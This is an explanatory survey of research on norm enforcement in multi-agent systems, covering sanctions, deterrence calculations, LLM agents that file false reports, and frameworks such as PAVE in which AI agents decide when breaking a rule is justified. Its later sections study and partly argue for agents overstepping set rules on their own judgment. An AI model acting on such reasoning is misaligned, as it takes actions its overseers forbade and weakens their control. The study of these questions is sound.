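An auction house that can detect when an agent opens a rival's sealed bid still has to decide how to get agents to comply. It can make opening the bid impossible, which is regimentation, or leave it possible and respond when it happens, which is enforcement. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe both as changes to a game. Their games are trees in which each branch is a move and each end point gives every player a payoff, a number for how good that outcome is for them.

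Suppose a buying agent's payoff is 1 if it reads the bid and 0 if it estimates the bid from past auctions.

| | Payoff for reading | Payoff for estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Norm announced, nothing else done | 1 | 0 |
| Regimentation | move removed | 0 |
| Enforcement | 0 | 1 |

Regimentation removes the forbidden branch from the game tree, so the agent estimates because it has no other move. Enforcement keeps every branch but changes the payoffs so that some lawful outcome is better for the agent than any violation. The agent can still read the bid, but doing so is irrational. Grossi and colleagues see this remaining freedom as one reason to prefer enforcement, because the writer of a norm cannot foresee every situation in which agents will have to apply it.

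### When prevention is possible

An institution can regiment a norm only if it controls the step that would break it. In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues describe two ways of doing this, which they take from the computer scientist Naftaly Minsky. The institution can intercept agents' messages or control what happens inside the agents. The auction server can intercept a request to open a sealed bid and refuse it. Controlling the agents from inside would require access to code that the retailers' software firms keep private.

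The auction house cannot block price-fixing conversations on other people's machines. Obligations are even harder to regiment, and Grossi and colleagues give the return of library books as a norm that nobody can regiment. A designer can sometimes solve this by requiring the act earlier. The auction house cannot force a winner to pay on Thursday, but it can refuse any bid that the bidder's deposit does not fully cover. This makes bidding less flexible, because an agent with a deposit of €500 can no longer bid €300 on each of two lots, even if it would probably win only one of them.

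A server that never opens a sealed bid early will also refuse an auditor who has a good reason to see one. Grossi and colleagues observe that policymakers often favour regimentation, which makes violations impossible, because agents make mistakes and prevention makes a system predictable. But policymakers make mistakes too, and Grossi and colleagues think this is why most people prefer enforcement, at least where the legal system is reliable.

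Grossi and colleagues describe a method between the two, which they call retarded preconditions. The institution lets an agent act, checks the result, and undoes the action if the result is unacceptable. For example, if a rule forbids throwing a six, the only way to regiment it is to forbid throwing the dice at all. With a retarded precondition, the player may throw, but a six does not count. The auction house could cancel a sale if it later finds in the log that the winner had opened a rival's bid. This works only for effects the institution can reverse. Cancelling the sale returns the drills, but the agent still knows its rival was willing to pay €280.

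### Kinds of sanction

Where violations remain possible, the institution needs a way to respond to them. Nardin and colleagues define a sanction as a reaction to a violation of a norm, or to compliance with it, whose main aim is to promote compliance. A consequence that nobody intends to have this effect is not a sanction. For example, if an agent breaks a norm by reading a bid, then misremembers the figure and overpays, its loss is not a sanction.

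Their classification has six dimensions, which they assembled from law, sociology, psychology and earlier work on agents:

- **Purpose** is the effect the sanction is meant to have. Punishment and reward change an agent's incentives. Incapacitation stops it from violating the norm for a limited time, guidance shows it how to comply, and enablement gives it the opportunity or means to do so.
- **Issuer** is formal if a recognised authority imposes the sanction and informal otherwise.
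- **Locus** is self-directed if the agent applying the sanction also receives it, as with guilt, and other-directed if another agent receives it.
- **Mode** is direct if the sanction affects its target immediately, and indirect if it works through what others do later.
- **Polarity** is positive or negative.
- **Discernability** is whether the target can easily notice the sanction.

The table applies them to responses that might follow in the auction.

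| Response | Purpose | Issuer | Locus | Mode | Polarity | Noticeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 fine for late payment | punishment | formal | other | direct | negative | yes |
| 30-day suspension | incapacitation | formal | other | direct | negative | yes |
| Advice to mark transfers with the lot number | guidance | formal | other | direct | positive | yes |
| Smaller deposit after a year of prompt payment | reward | formal | other | direct | positive | yes |
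| A seller trusts the agent less | punishment | informal | self | indirect | negative | no |
| A seller warns other sellers | punishment | informal | other | indirect | negative | no |

The loss of trust is self-directed because the seller changes only its own beliefs, even though they are about someone else. The seller may later refuse to deal with the agent, which may not know why. Nardin and colleagues point out that an agent cannot easily connect an unnoticed sanction with the action that caused it, so such a sanction is a poor way to teach a norm. However, the target is less likely to retaliate.

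Several responses can suit the same violation. In Nardin and colleagues' main example, three neighbours with solar panels agree to sell at least 350 kWh each in a month when they are all on holiday. A broker pays 5 cents per kWh if the group supplies at least 1,000 kWh, and 2 cents otherwise. One neighbour, Mary, has neglected to have her panel serviced, and it breaks down. If it produces nothing, the group earns $14 instead of $52.50. The others can demand compensation, suggest regular servicing, trust Mary less or warn other people about her. Compensation would cover their loss, but advice about servicing may do more to prevent another breakdown.

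Nardin and colleagues found that most earlier agent designs offered only one type of sanction, or attached a fixed sanction to each norm and applied it automatically. Human institutions are more flexible, and the researchers want agents to be able to choose sanctions in the same way.

### From detection to application

The process that Nardin and colleagues propose extends a four-stage model by Balke and Villatoro. It divides the work among five roles, which one program or many can fill:

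1. A detector recognises that an agent has violated or complied with a norm.
2. An evaluator decides whether to apply a sanction, and which one.
3. An executor applies it.
4. A controller records the sanction and watches whether the target's behaviour changes.
5. A legislator revises the norms and the available sanctions in the light of the results.

The roles share two stores of information. De Jure holds the official norms and the sanctions linked to them. De Facto holds the record of what agents did, which sanctions followed and how well they worked. The two can differ, for example when an auction's official penalty for late payment is €50 but nobody has collected it for a year. An evaluator that consults both stores will know this.

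Nardin and colleagues built no software for the process, but Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, implemented part of it. They argue that central enforcement becomes impractical in large, distributed systems, so the agents themselves need to hold the norms and decide on sanctions. In their language, NPL(s), a programmer writes sanctions as separate rules that a norm can trigger. A simplified version for the auction might read:

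```
norm pay:      won(A,L,P) -> obligation(A, paid(L,P), '2 days')
               if unfulfilled: late(A)
sanction-rule late(A): not emergency(A) -> sanction(A, fine(50))

norm collect:  sanction(A, fine(X)) -> obligation(cashier, collect(A,X), '1 day')
               if unfulfilled: neglect
sanction-rule neglect -> sanction(cashier, removal)
```

When a winner misses the deadline, the program evaluates the rule `late`. Unless the winner is in an emergency, the program adds the fact that the winner owes a €50 fine. That fact activates the norm `collect`, which obliges another agent, the cashier, to collect the money within a day. If the cashier fails, it can be removed from the system. Because the sanction rules are separate, the auction house can change the fine or the exemption without changing the duty to pay.

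The program only works out which sanctions are due. An agent or another part of the system has to carry them out. In their version of this example, Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can remove the negligent enforcer.

Yan and colleagues also applied the language to the control system of a laboratory bottling plant. One agent checks how accurately a valve fills each bottle. If the valve agent's record falls below a threshold, the checking agent orders it to adjust its estimate of the flow rate. After three bad bottles in a row, it orders the valve to clean itself. After five, an agent higher up stops sending orders to that filling station and asks a person to repair it. Yan and colleagues class all these responses as negative sanctions, but recalibrating a valve is closer to guidance. Unlike a fine, it improves the next bottle even if the valve agent has nothing to lose. They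 have not yet measured how the plant performs with these sanctions.

### The institution as an agent

An institution that chooses its sanctions is itself making decisions, and agents can try to predict them. Boella and van der Torre, in *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, therefore model the normative system as an agent with beliefs and goals of its own. On their definition, an agent is obliged by the institution to do something, such as pay on time, if four conditions hold:

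- The institution wants the agent to pay on time and to adopt this as its own decision.
- The institution wants there to be no violation, but if the agent does not pay, it has the goal of counting this as a violation.
- The institution would rather not impose a sanction, but if it counts the behaviour as a violation, it has the goal of sanctioning the agent.
- The agent wants to avoid the sanction.

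The definition separates two decisions that a fixed penalty combines. If a payment arrives one minute late, the auction house first decides whether to count it as a violation and then whether to fine the agent. A buying agent deciding whether to pay late has to predict both decisions. Boella and van der Torre attribute goals to the institution, whose software need not contain any, as a way of predicting its behaviour, which is also the only evidence for those goals.

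Boella and van der Torre's model has several levels of authority. In their example, a member of an online community must give all other members access to its files, but believes that one of them would damage its system. It may prefer to refuse that member access and accept temporary exclusion from the community. To predict the refusal, the member asking for access has to predict how the community's central authority will react to it. Boella and van der Torre add that a higher authority's rules should concern what local authorities enforce, because a norm that nobody enforces has no effect. If a trade regulator requires the auction house to ban price-fixing, the auction house has to treat price-fixing as a violation and punish it, as well as publish the ban.

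Grossi and colleagues use game theory to arrive at the same problem. When an agent rather than an automatic mechanism imposes the sanctions, that agent becomes another player in the game, with its own choices. The table adapts their example, with the buying agent's payoff first and the enforcer's second.

| | Enforcer neglects its duty | Enforcer does its duty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the bid | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
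| Agent estimates | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The enforcer does better by doing its duty whatever the agent chooses, so the agent does better by estimating. These choices form the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. This result depends on the enforcer's payoffs, the second number in each cell. If the enforcer lost more than it gained by punishing a violator, it would neglect its duty, and the agent would read the bid.

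The enforcer therefore needs a reason to act, which requires another norm and perhaps another enforcer. According to Grossi and colleagues, this can go on forever unless the norms at some level are regimented or enforced automatically. They also cite Boella and van der Torre's argument that enforcers can control one another as long as they do not cooperate. That condition is hard to meet in an auction where the original offence is secret cooperation.

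### The deterrence calculation

Suppose a goal is worth 100 to an agent. A forbidden plan for reaching it costs 20, and a lawful plan costs 60.

| Choice | Value to the agent without sanctions |
|---|---|
| Forbidden plan | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Lawful plan | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Give up the goal | 0 |

The expected sanction is the fine F multiplied by the probability p that the agent will have to pay it. The agent prefers the lawful plan if 80 − pF is less than 40, so the expected sanction must be above 40. If the goal itself is illegal, there is no lawful plan, and the agent's only alternative is to give up. The expected sanction must then be above 80. The fine has to exceed these amounts:

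| Detection rate | To deter the forbidden plan | To deter the illegal goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 1,600 |

The columns differ because of what the agent gives up by complying. An agent that switches to a lawful plan still reaches its goal, so only the difference in cost, 60 − 20, matters. An agent with an illegal goal must give up the goal to comply, and so loses its whole value. If the goal becomes worth 200, an expected sanction above 40 still deters the forbidden plan, but deterring the illegal goal now takes more than 180. A fixed fine for reading bids can therefore work for both cheap and expensive lots, while a fine for price-fixing should rise with the potential profit. Price-fixing is also harder to detect because it leaves fewer traces on the auction house's server, so its penalty may belong several rows further down the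 table.

The auction house can also reduce the necessary fine by making compliance cheaper. If publishing past prices cut the cost of the lawful plan from 60 to 30, the expected sanction would need to exceed only 10. This does not help when the goal itself is illegal.

The auction house can also take away the gain by cancelling the sale whenever it catches a bid-reader, so that the agent loses the goal's value of 100 as well as the fine. At a detection rate of 0.2, the necessary fine falls from 200 to 100 for the forbidden plan and from 400 to 300 for the illegal goal.

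A fine that only matches the harm usually deters too little. Suppose an agent reads a rival's bid of €280 and wins with €281 when it would otherwise have bid €300. The agent gains €19 and the seller loses €19, but at a detection rate of 0.2 the fine must exceed €95 to deter this. Nardin and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith in which people said they favoured deterrence when making laws, but based their punishments mainly on what the offender deserved. An institution whose staff set penalties case by case may therefore set them too low to deter.

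### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that the agent compares average outcomes, is indifferent to risk, and knows the fine and the chance of paying it. Yan and colleagues describe one such agent, designed by Fagundes and others, which weighs the cost of a violation against the probability of detection.

Detection is only part of that probability, because the auction house must also count the behaviour as a violation and collect the fine. If it detects half of all offences, treats 80 per cent of those as violations and collects half the fines, the agent pays in only 20 per cent of cases. Better monitoring would then raise that figure no more than an equal improvement in collection.

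A fine deters an agent only up to the amount the agent can be made to pay. If the auction house can take only a deposit of 150, the largest expected sanction at a detection rate of 0.2 is 30, which is too little to deter either violation, even if the announced fine is 1,000. To deter them, the auction house has to raise the deposit or raise the detection rate above about 27 per cent for the forbidden plan and 53 per cent for the illegal goal.

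Agents can also limit sanctions by changing identity. If an agent can abandon its account and return under a new name for 25, no sanction on the old account can cost it more than 25. Registering the retailer behind each agent removes this limit, as long as the retailer cannot change its own identity just as cheaply.

Other agents do not respond to fines in the expected way. A program that always obeys its norms does not need fines, and an agent whose policy was fixed in training may not react to a penalty the auction house introduces later. In the toner experiment described earlier, mentioning a small fine made one language model much less likely to obey the purchasing rule. In such cases the fine has to influence the retailer, which can replace or retrain its agent.

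Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. If an agent that follows the lawful plan has a probability q of being fined by mistake, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 40. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.05, the fine must exceed about 267 instead of 200. If the auction house is as likely to fine a compliant agent as a violator, no fine is large enough to deter violations.

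Grossi and colleagues warn that after imposing a severe sanction, an institution may have no means left to prevent further violations. If the penalty for reading one bid is permanent exclusion, an agent that has read one and expects to be caught might as well read the rest and join a price-fixing ring too.

### Harsher fines and more frequent updates

In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman tested fines of different sizes in a simulation where both the agents and the institution learn. Five players take turns consuming a shared resource, up to 1,500 units each per round. After each round, the resource R grows by 0.3R(1 − R/50,000). Growth peaks at 3,750 units per round, when R is 25,000. That is half of what the five players can take in a round. If they use up the resource, it never recovers.

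A sixth agent, the regulator, sets a limit on consumption and a multiplier that determines the fine for exceeding it. Its reward depends on how much all the players consume over time, so it has a reason to keep the resource productive. The players and the regulator learn by reinforcement. Cheang and colleagues ran each version of the simulation ten times.

One experiment varied how often the regulator could change the rules, from every 50 player turns to every 500. With updates every 50 turns, total consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, higher than in any other version. For comparison, the largest steady harvest over a full 1,000-turn episode would be 750,000 units. Groups with updates every 500 turns never reached the levels of those with updates every 50 or 100.

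However, consumption in the best version fell by about a third around the 4,000th episode. Cheang and colleagues suspect an instability common in reinforcement learning but did not establish the cause. A regulator that acts every 500 turns also makes only two decisions in a full episode, compared with 20 for one that acts every 50. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of reacting quickly from that of more practice.

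The other experiment fixed the fine multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator set only the limit. Groups with multipliers of 2 and 3 settled at higher consumption than those with 0.5 and 1. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier as well produced no noticeable further gain. Cheang and colleagues suggest that larger fines give learners a clearer signal. The deterrence calculation is a simpler explanation, if fines are proportional to the excess. At a multiplier of 0.5, a player keeps half the value of every unit it takes over the limit, so it still gains by breaking the rule. It breaks even at a multiplier of 1 and loses at anything higher.

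Cheang and colleagues do not know whether even harsher fines would help. The regulator in their simulation sees only totals, such as how much of the resource is left, but the simulation automatically fines every player who exceeds the limit. The results therefore show the effect of the fine's size only when detection is reliable. An auction house that catches one bid-reader in five cannot assume that doubling the fine will have the same effect as in the simulation.

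### Reporting and removal

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* examines whether the right agents are removed from a system, a sanction after which they earn nothing. Language-model agents compete in three environments, where they advertise products to simulated users of a social network, run rival chatbot services, or fish in a shared lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Half the agents in each population are bad. The researchers either trained them on unrelated bad data or instructed them to win aggressively, in some cases with hints or explicit orders to misuse the reporting system. They ran each setting eight times, with 15 rounds per simulation.

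They compared five ways of acting on reports. The simplest removes every agent that another agent reports. The second has a small language model check each report first. The third also removes the reporter if the check rejects its report. The last two weight reports by the reporter's record, one with equal penalties for false reports and the other with escalating penalties. The scores below measure how well each method removed violators while sparing compliant agents. Higher scores are better, and removing agents at random scores 1.

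| Method | Social network, bad training | Chatbots, bad training | Fishing, bad training | Chatbots, ordered to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Weight by record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Weight by record, escalating | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

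Removing agents that filed false reports gave both the best and the worst results among the chatbots. It worked best when bad agents had orders to misuse reports, because they filed so many false ones that the rule quickly removed them. It did worse than chance when agents were bad only because of their training, because it also removed good agents for honest mistakes and for errors by the checking model. An auction house that does not know which kind of bad agent it will face would do better with escalating penalties, which never removed an agent for a false report alone.

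Suppose a dishonest agent has filed four true reports and four false ones. With equal weights, its reliability is (2 + 4)/(3 + 4 + 4), or about 0.55, not far below a newcomer's 0.67. If each false report counts three times as much as a true one, its reliability is 0.32. In the escalating version, the false reports count 3, 6, 9 and 12, and its reliability is 0.16. If the agent keeps filing equal numbers of true and false reports, its reliability keeps falling under escalation but levels off under the other two rules.

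These scores measure how accurately the system removed violators, not whether the threat of removal deterred violations. They also use a strict standard, since removing an agent counts as correct if it committed even one violation in 15 rounds.

### Mild social signals

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, asked whether disapproval could partly replace punishment. They simulated a pandemic with 100 learning agents, 30 of them infected at the start. Each agent moves between its home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic to pursue its goals. The norm bars infected agents from public places, and the sanction is forced quarantine at home.

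They compared five societies. One had no social reactions, and one used only quarantine. The other three used quarantine less often and added either explicit warnings, expressions of emotion, or hints. A hint is an implicit sign of approval or disapproval, such as coldness towards somebody who is sniffling. The receiver also interprets it as a sign of a possible future sanction. The framework with hints is called Nest. The table gives averages over 20 runs, as percentages of all agents.

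| Society | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 46.3 | 41.0 | 82.4 |
| Quarantine only | 77.6 | 19.8 | 36.7 |
| Quarantine and warnings | 76.3 | 20.8 | 35.3 |
| Quarantine and emotions | 67.1 | 29.1 | 32.7 |
| Quarantine and hints (Nest) | 97.5 | 2.1 | 93.6 |

Nest agents also achieved more of their goals, and the system hardly ever had to quarantine them. This large improvement does not show that mild signals can replace sanctions, because Nest also kept forced quarantine. Replacing sanctions can be risky. In the society with emotions, expressed disapproval replaced some quarantines, and more agents died than with quarantine alone.

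Hints may also have had an advantage unrelated to their mildness. Tzeng and colleagues kept the overall frequency of communication the same in each society with reactions, but the messages carried different information. An expressed emotion affected an agent's reward immediately, a warning informed the agent of a possible future punishment, and a hint did both. A fairer test of mildness would compare hints with warnings that also had an immediate effect.

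The vaccination figures may reflect a side effect of punishment. Infected agents must avoid public places, including the clinic, so the threat of quarantine may have discouraged visits that would have protected them. Tzeng and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it would not alone explain the high vaccination rate in Nest, where the same ban applied.

### Who pays for punishment, and who suffers by mistake

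In Tzeng and colleagues' simulation, a healthy agent looks ill to others 20 per cent of the time, so an agent that has broken no rule can attract disapproval or end up in quarantine. They also assume that all communication is honest, though they acknowledge that people deceive each other and withhold information. In an auction, a rival could use a cold reply or a false warning to drive an honest bidder away from a lot.

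Hidden sanctions make such mistakes harder to correct. A retailer that is fined can produce its bank statement, but one whose reputation suffers from private warnings may never learn of the accusation. Nardin and colleagues mention two remedies from research on reputation. A system can give less weight to reports from untrustworthy sources, and it can reward agents for sharing information. Rewards alone would increase the number of reports without making them more accurate, so the auction house would need both.

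Checking reports also costs money, so an auction house that investigates every report spends more as reports increase, and a dishonest agent can file another one each round for free. In 8 of the 12 settings in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, weighting reports with escalating penalties cost less than checking every report, because reports from unreliable agents often triggered no check. It cost more in the other four, including 71 per cent more when the advertising agents had orders to misuse reports.

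The alternative is to leave punishment to the victims, who then bear the burden of it. Nardin and colleagues give the example of a customer who has a strong case over a power cut but does not sue because the courts are too slow. An energy broker in the same scenario cannot even switch suppliers, because only one in the region is large enough. A small seller in the auction may likewise put up with late payment from its biggest customer.

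Cheang and colleagues object to private punishment for a different reason. It works only if the system allows agents to harm each other, which they compare to expecting burglary victims to fight the burglars. They conclude that a central regulator may be necessary where agents are not allowed to retaliate and will not reliably act for the common good. In their simulation, detecting violations and collecting fines costs nothing, but a real auction house would have to cover these expenses from fees or fines. If it relied on fines, its income would fall as agents committed fewer violations.

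## Justified violations and the revision of norms

A fine that deters dishonest agents also deters an agent that has a good reason to break the rule. Suppose a rival's bid file contains malicious code that will erase every bid at noon, and nobody at the auction house answers. A buying agent could open the sealed bid and remove the code, but it may leave the file alone to avoid the fine. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out this drawback of sanctions in *When and How to Violate Norms*. The institution can waive the fine afterwards, but only if it agrees that the violation was justified. The paper cites Gandhi and Mandela as people whose rulers did not agree.

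### Rules and the values behind them

*Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) uses the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A designer who puts bollards at every entrance can prove that no vehicle will get in. But if somebody has a heart attack in the middle of the park, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, so a rule meant to protect people in the park endangers one of them. The designer could add an exception for ambulances, but nobody can list every exception in advance.

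One proposal is to give agents the values that norms serve, such as safety, and a ranking of those values. The agent then considers which values each action would promote or harm. The worked example is the British rule of driving on the left, which serves progress and safety. A stationary obstacle blocks the agent's lane, and the agent can stop safely.

| Agent's action | Oncoming car continues | Oncoming car stops | No oncoming car |
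|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | agent makes no progress | neither makes progress | agent makes no progress |
| Change lane | head-on collision | only the other car is delayed | no harm |
| Mount the pavement | pedestrians at risk | pedestrians at risk | pedestrians at risk |

With a car approaching, most drivers would stop behind the obstacle, though a reckless one might pull out and rely on the other driver to brake. On an empty road, changing lane breaks the rule but harms nobody. Mounting the pavement would also get the agent past the obstacle, so its values help it decide how to break the rule as well as whether to. Bench-Capon and Modgil count any departure from the main rule as a violation, even if the law already makes an exception for it, so an agent that changes lane here may not be breaking the law.

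The result depends on the ranking, so somebody has to make sure it is acceptable. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving it from court decisions and from stories with a moral, such as fables. They advise against extracting it from large datasets, which are good for finding rules but not rare exceptions. They also mention a constraint from earlier work, that an agent should not rank its own lesser values above more important values of others. Several rankings may meet this constraint, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think some variety among agents could be useful.

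### Good and bad reasons for deviating

Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, ask which reasons justify breaking a norm. They use court cases, in which lawyers have argued over real disputes at length, whereas most earlier researchers tested their answers on their own examples. They group the possible reasons into the interests of the person the agent serves, that person's values, the public interest, and protest against the norm.

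An agent's reason for violating a norm is subject to three tests adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For example, a self-driving car might cross to the wrong side of the road and give avoiding a collision as its reason.

- **Objective validity:** was a collision really about to happen?
- **Subjective validity:** did the car believe that it was?
- **Practical validity:** was it wise, in that traffic, to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one?

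In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the mooring, so it was not trespass. In *Tarasoff*, a patient told his therapist that he planned to kill a woman, and later did so. The California Supreme Court allowed her parents' claim that the therapist should have warned her, so keeping a patient's secret can itself be wrong. Singh and Singh add that an agent has no duty to break a norm if it could not have foreseen the harm that obeying would cause.

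The same deviation can be valid for one reason and invalid for another. Singh and Singh give the example of a volunteer who helps poor borrowers apply for loans and overstates a client's income. If the aim is to get the client an expensive house, the client may end up with payments they cannot afford, and the deviation fails the objective test. If the aim is to offset the bank's bias against minorities, Singh and Singh think the deviation could pass all three tests.

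The cases illustrate this framework more than they test it. Some combinations of reason and test have no case, and the case given for another is a ban on smoking in aircraft, which is a law rather than a deviation from one. The main example of protest is the boxer Muhammad Ali, who refused to be drafted into the US military. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the draft board had given no reason for denying him an exemption, so the decision does not show that courts accept protest as a justification.

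### Four types of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as intentional violation and divide it into four types.

| Type | Example | Attitude to being seen | Attitude to the sanction | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | hides | wants to avoid it | sanction, and check the monitoring |
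| Norm exception | the taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | indifferent | expects a waiver | record the breach, and waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | activists post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks and breastfeeding | wants to be seen | accepts it | sanction, and record the protest for a review of the rule |
| Trolling | a car always speeds because its owner wants to show that the rich can ignore the law | wants to be seen | wants it | sanction, and exclude from reform of the rule |

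The types also differ in the arguments the agent can offer. In a norm exception, the agent can offer a justification, which is a reason why the institution should not sanction the agent. A civil disobedient explains why the rule should change, while a troll offers no argument.

Unlike a justification, an excuse claims that the agent could not have complied, so Slavkovik and colleagues link it mainly to unintentional violations. They cite five kinds: lack of knowledge, lack of ability, a conflict between norms, doubt about what counts as what, and the fact that everybody does it. In the auction, an agent that paid late because the bank's system failed has an excuse based on lack of ability. The two agents that accidentally took turns winning have an excuse based on doubt about what counts as price-fixing.

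Whistleblowing does not fit the scheme, and Slavkovik and colleagues leave it out. An agent that anonymously leaked evidence of a price-fixing ring would break the confidentiality norm for the public good, but it would hide, as a direct disobedient does.

### Monitoring, assessment and dispatch

To sort violations into these types, Slavkovik and colleagues separate the norms from the enforcement policy, which specifies the sanctions and when to waive them. A waiver then leaves the breach on record and the norm unchanged. For the agent that opened the infected bid file, the procedure would run as follows:

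1. **Monitoring.** The institution opens a case and finds that the agent broke the ban on reading sealed bids. If information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to fill the gap before going further.
2. **Assessment.** It checks the agent's argument against the evidence. If the justification holds up and the policy permits a waiver, the case is a norm exception. Otherwise, a valid excuse makes the violation unintentional. Civil disobedience requires a public act, a valid explanation, a declared protest and a readiness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires a public act without any argument, together with signs such as boasting that the agent wants the sanction. Everything else is direct disobedience.
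3. **Dispatch.** The institution sends the case to the response for its type. If new evidence changes the type later, it records the change.

An agent's choice can also be modelled before it acts, by comparing its options in pairs. Each reason has one weight for how strongly it supports an option and another for how strongly it counts against the alternative. In the example of the banned images, the reasons for public protest total 8 in favour of protest and 5 against obeying. The reasons for obeying total 4 in favour of obeying and 3 against protest. Protest is acceptable because the weight in its favour (8) is at least as great as the weight against it (3). It is required because the weight against obeying (5) is greater than the weight in favour of obeying (4). If the threat of a longer ban added one point in favour of obeying, those last two weights would be equal, so protest would still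 be acceptable but no longer required.

No one has tested the architecture empirically. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that they would have learned less from a toy implementation than from conceptual analysis. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave for future work the agent's right to contest a decision. No one therefore knows how often a working version would confuse a protester with a troll.

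### An experiment with language models

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, did build agents that decide when to break a rule. Each agent runs on a language model, which scores the legitimacy of a violation from 1 to 100 using three tests:

- **Necessity:** would compliance cause real harm?
- **Proportionality:** is the violation the smallest that would do?
- **No alternatives:** is there no lawful action with the same outcome?

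If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must comply, whatever it would gain by violating the norm. The model sets the threshold once, from a description of the agent's character. Thresholds ranged from 40 for a risk-taking fashion designer to 75 for a retired teacher.

Yehia and colleagues tested the agents in a simulated town. In one scenario, eight agents had to escape a café fire through a junction with a red light. In another, traffic officers stood along the escape route and told agents to hold back. In the third, agents who were 15 minutes late for a meeting saw others cross against the light. They ran each scenario five times with each of four older language models. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o. The ordinary agents had memory and planning but none of PAVE's components.

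| Behaviour | PAVE | PAVE without the threshold | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke traffic rules to escape the fire | 81 | 86 | 12 |
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2 | 21 | 31 |
| Obeyed the officer | 94 | 78 | 16 |
| Copied the jaywalkers | 4 | 39 | 58 |

PAVE agents started following the rules again about 42 simulated seconds after leaving the area of the fire. The ordinary agents often queued at the red light, because their software rated the fire as no more important than routine events. Thirty human judges rated the plausibility of PAVE's decisions at an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary agents' decisions. The smallest model, GPT-4o-mini, did worse with PAVE than the other models did. It broke rules to escape in 62 per cent of decisions and obeyed the officer in 71 per cent.

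These numbers mostly show that the models followed instructions. The prompt for scoring legitimacy includes two worked examples, a nearby fire with a score of 92 and time pressure with a score of 12. A later prompt includes an instruction that an agent escaping a fire should not take a parked bicycle. Yehia and colleagues say that police presence deters their agents as it does real offenders, although they did not design the agents to behave this way. But the prompt includes an instruction to score the risk higher when an officer is near. A better test would use emergencies that are not in the prompt, or ones where people disagree about what is justified.

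The personal thresholds are also questionable. When one agent was 12 tiles from the fire, its legitimacy score was 68, just above its threshold of 65, so it kept going the wrong way down a one-way street. With the same score, the retired teacher would have had to stop. Whether a violation is legitimate should not depend on the violator's temperament, although it makes sense for cautious people to behave differently.

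### Necessity and the two kinds of violation

PAVE's tests work well for illegitimate actions. The agent that opened the infected file passes all three, because complying would have destroyed every bid, the agent opened only one file, and nobody at the auction house answered.

When an agent bids on a single lot, reading a rival's bid can save money but cannot win the lot if the agent's full budget would not. Suppose a hospital urgently needs the generator in lot 12 and can spend €5,000. Its agent reads a rival's bid of €4,200 and wins by bidding €4,201. A bid of €5,000 would also have won, and if the rival had bid €5,500, reading the bid would not have helped.

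Any agent with an illegal goal passes the test of alternatives, because such a goal can never be reached lawfully. Whether the violation is justified therefore depends on the other two tests. An ordinary price-fixer, for example, fails the test of necessity, because it would lose only profit by complying.

Suppose a storm causes a shortage of generators. Five hospitals need one each, and only five are for sale at auction. The hospitals' agents agree that each will bid for a different generator, which the auction rules count as price-fixing. Having this agreement is an illegal goal, but the agents pursue it only as a means to the permitted goal of giving every hospital power. Necessity could excuse it in the same way as a forbidden action, provided that the auction house could not have shared out the generators itself.

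It is hard to see how necessity could excuse an illegal goal at the top of an agent's plan, because a thing is necessary for some further purpose and this goal has none. A troll has such a goal, since it wants the violation itself. This argument follows from the definitions of the two kinds of violation, but it does not appear in any of the accounts above.

The sources do not settle whether necessity can excuse a forbidden goal. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's example, an ambulance brings about a forbidden state, a vehicle in the park. They also quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may lawfully take another's property, an otherwise forbidden action. Their method considers only which values a step promotes or harms, so a sufficiently important value could in principle justify either a forbidden state or a forbidden action. Slavkovik and colleagues leave the limits of waivers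 to the enforcement policy.

The closest court case in Singh and Singh is *Re A*, in which the English Court of Appeal allowed an operation that would save one conjoined twin and certainly kill the other. Both would have died without it. The doctors foresaw the death but did not aim at it, so their goal was permitted rather than illegal, though they could not achieve it without causing harm. Courts have not always been so lenient, even when only the means were illegal. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention that Victorian England transported people for stealing food.

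### From violations to new norms

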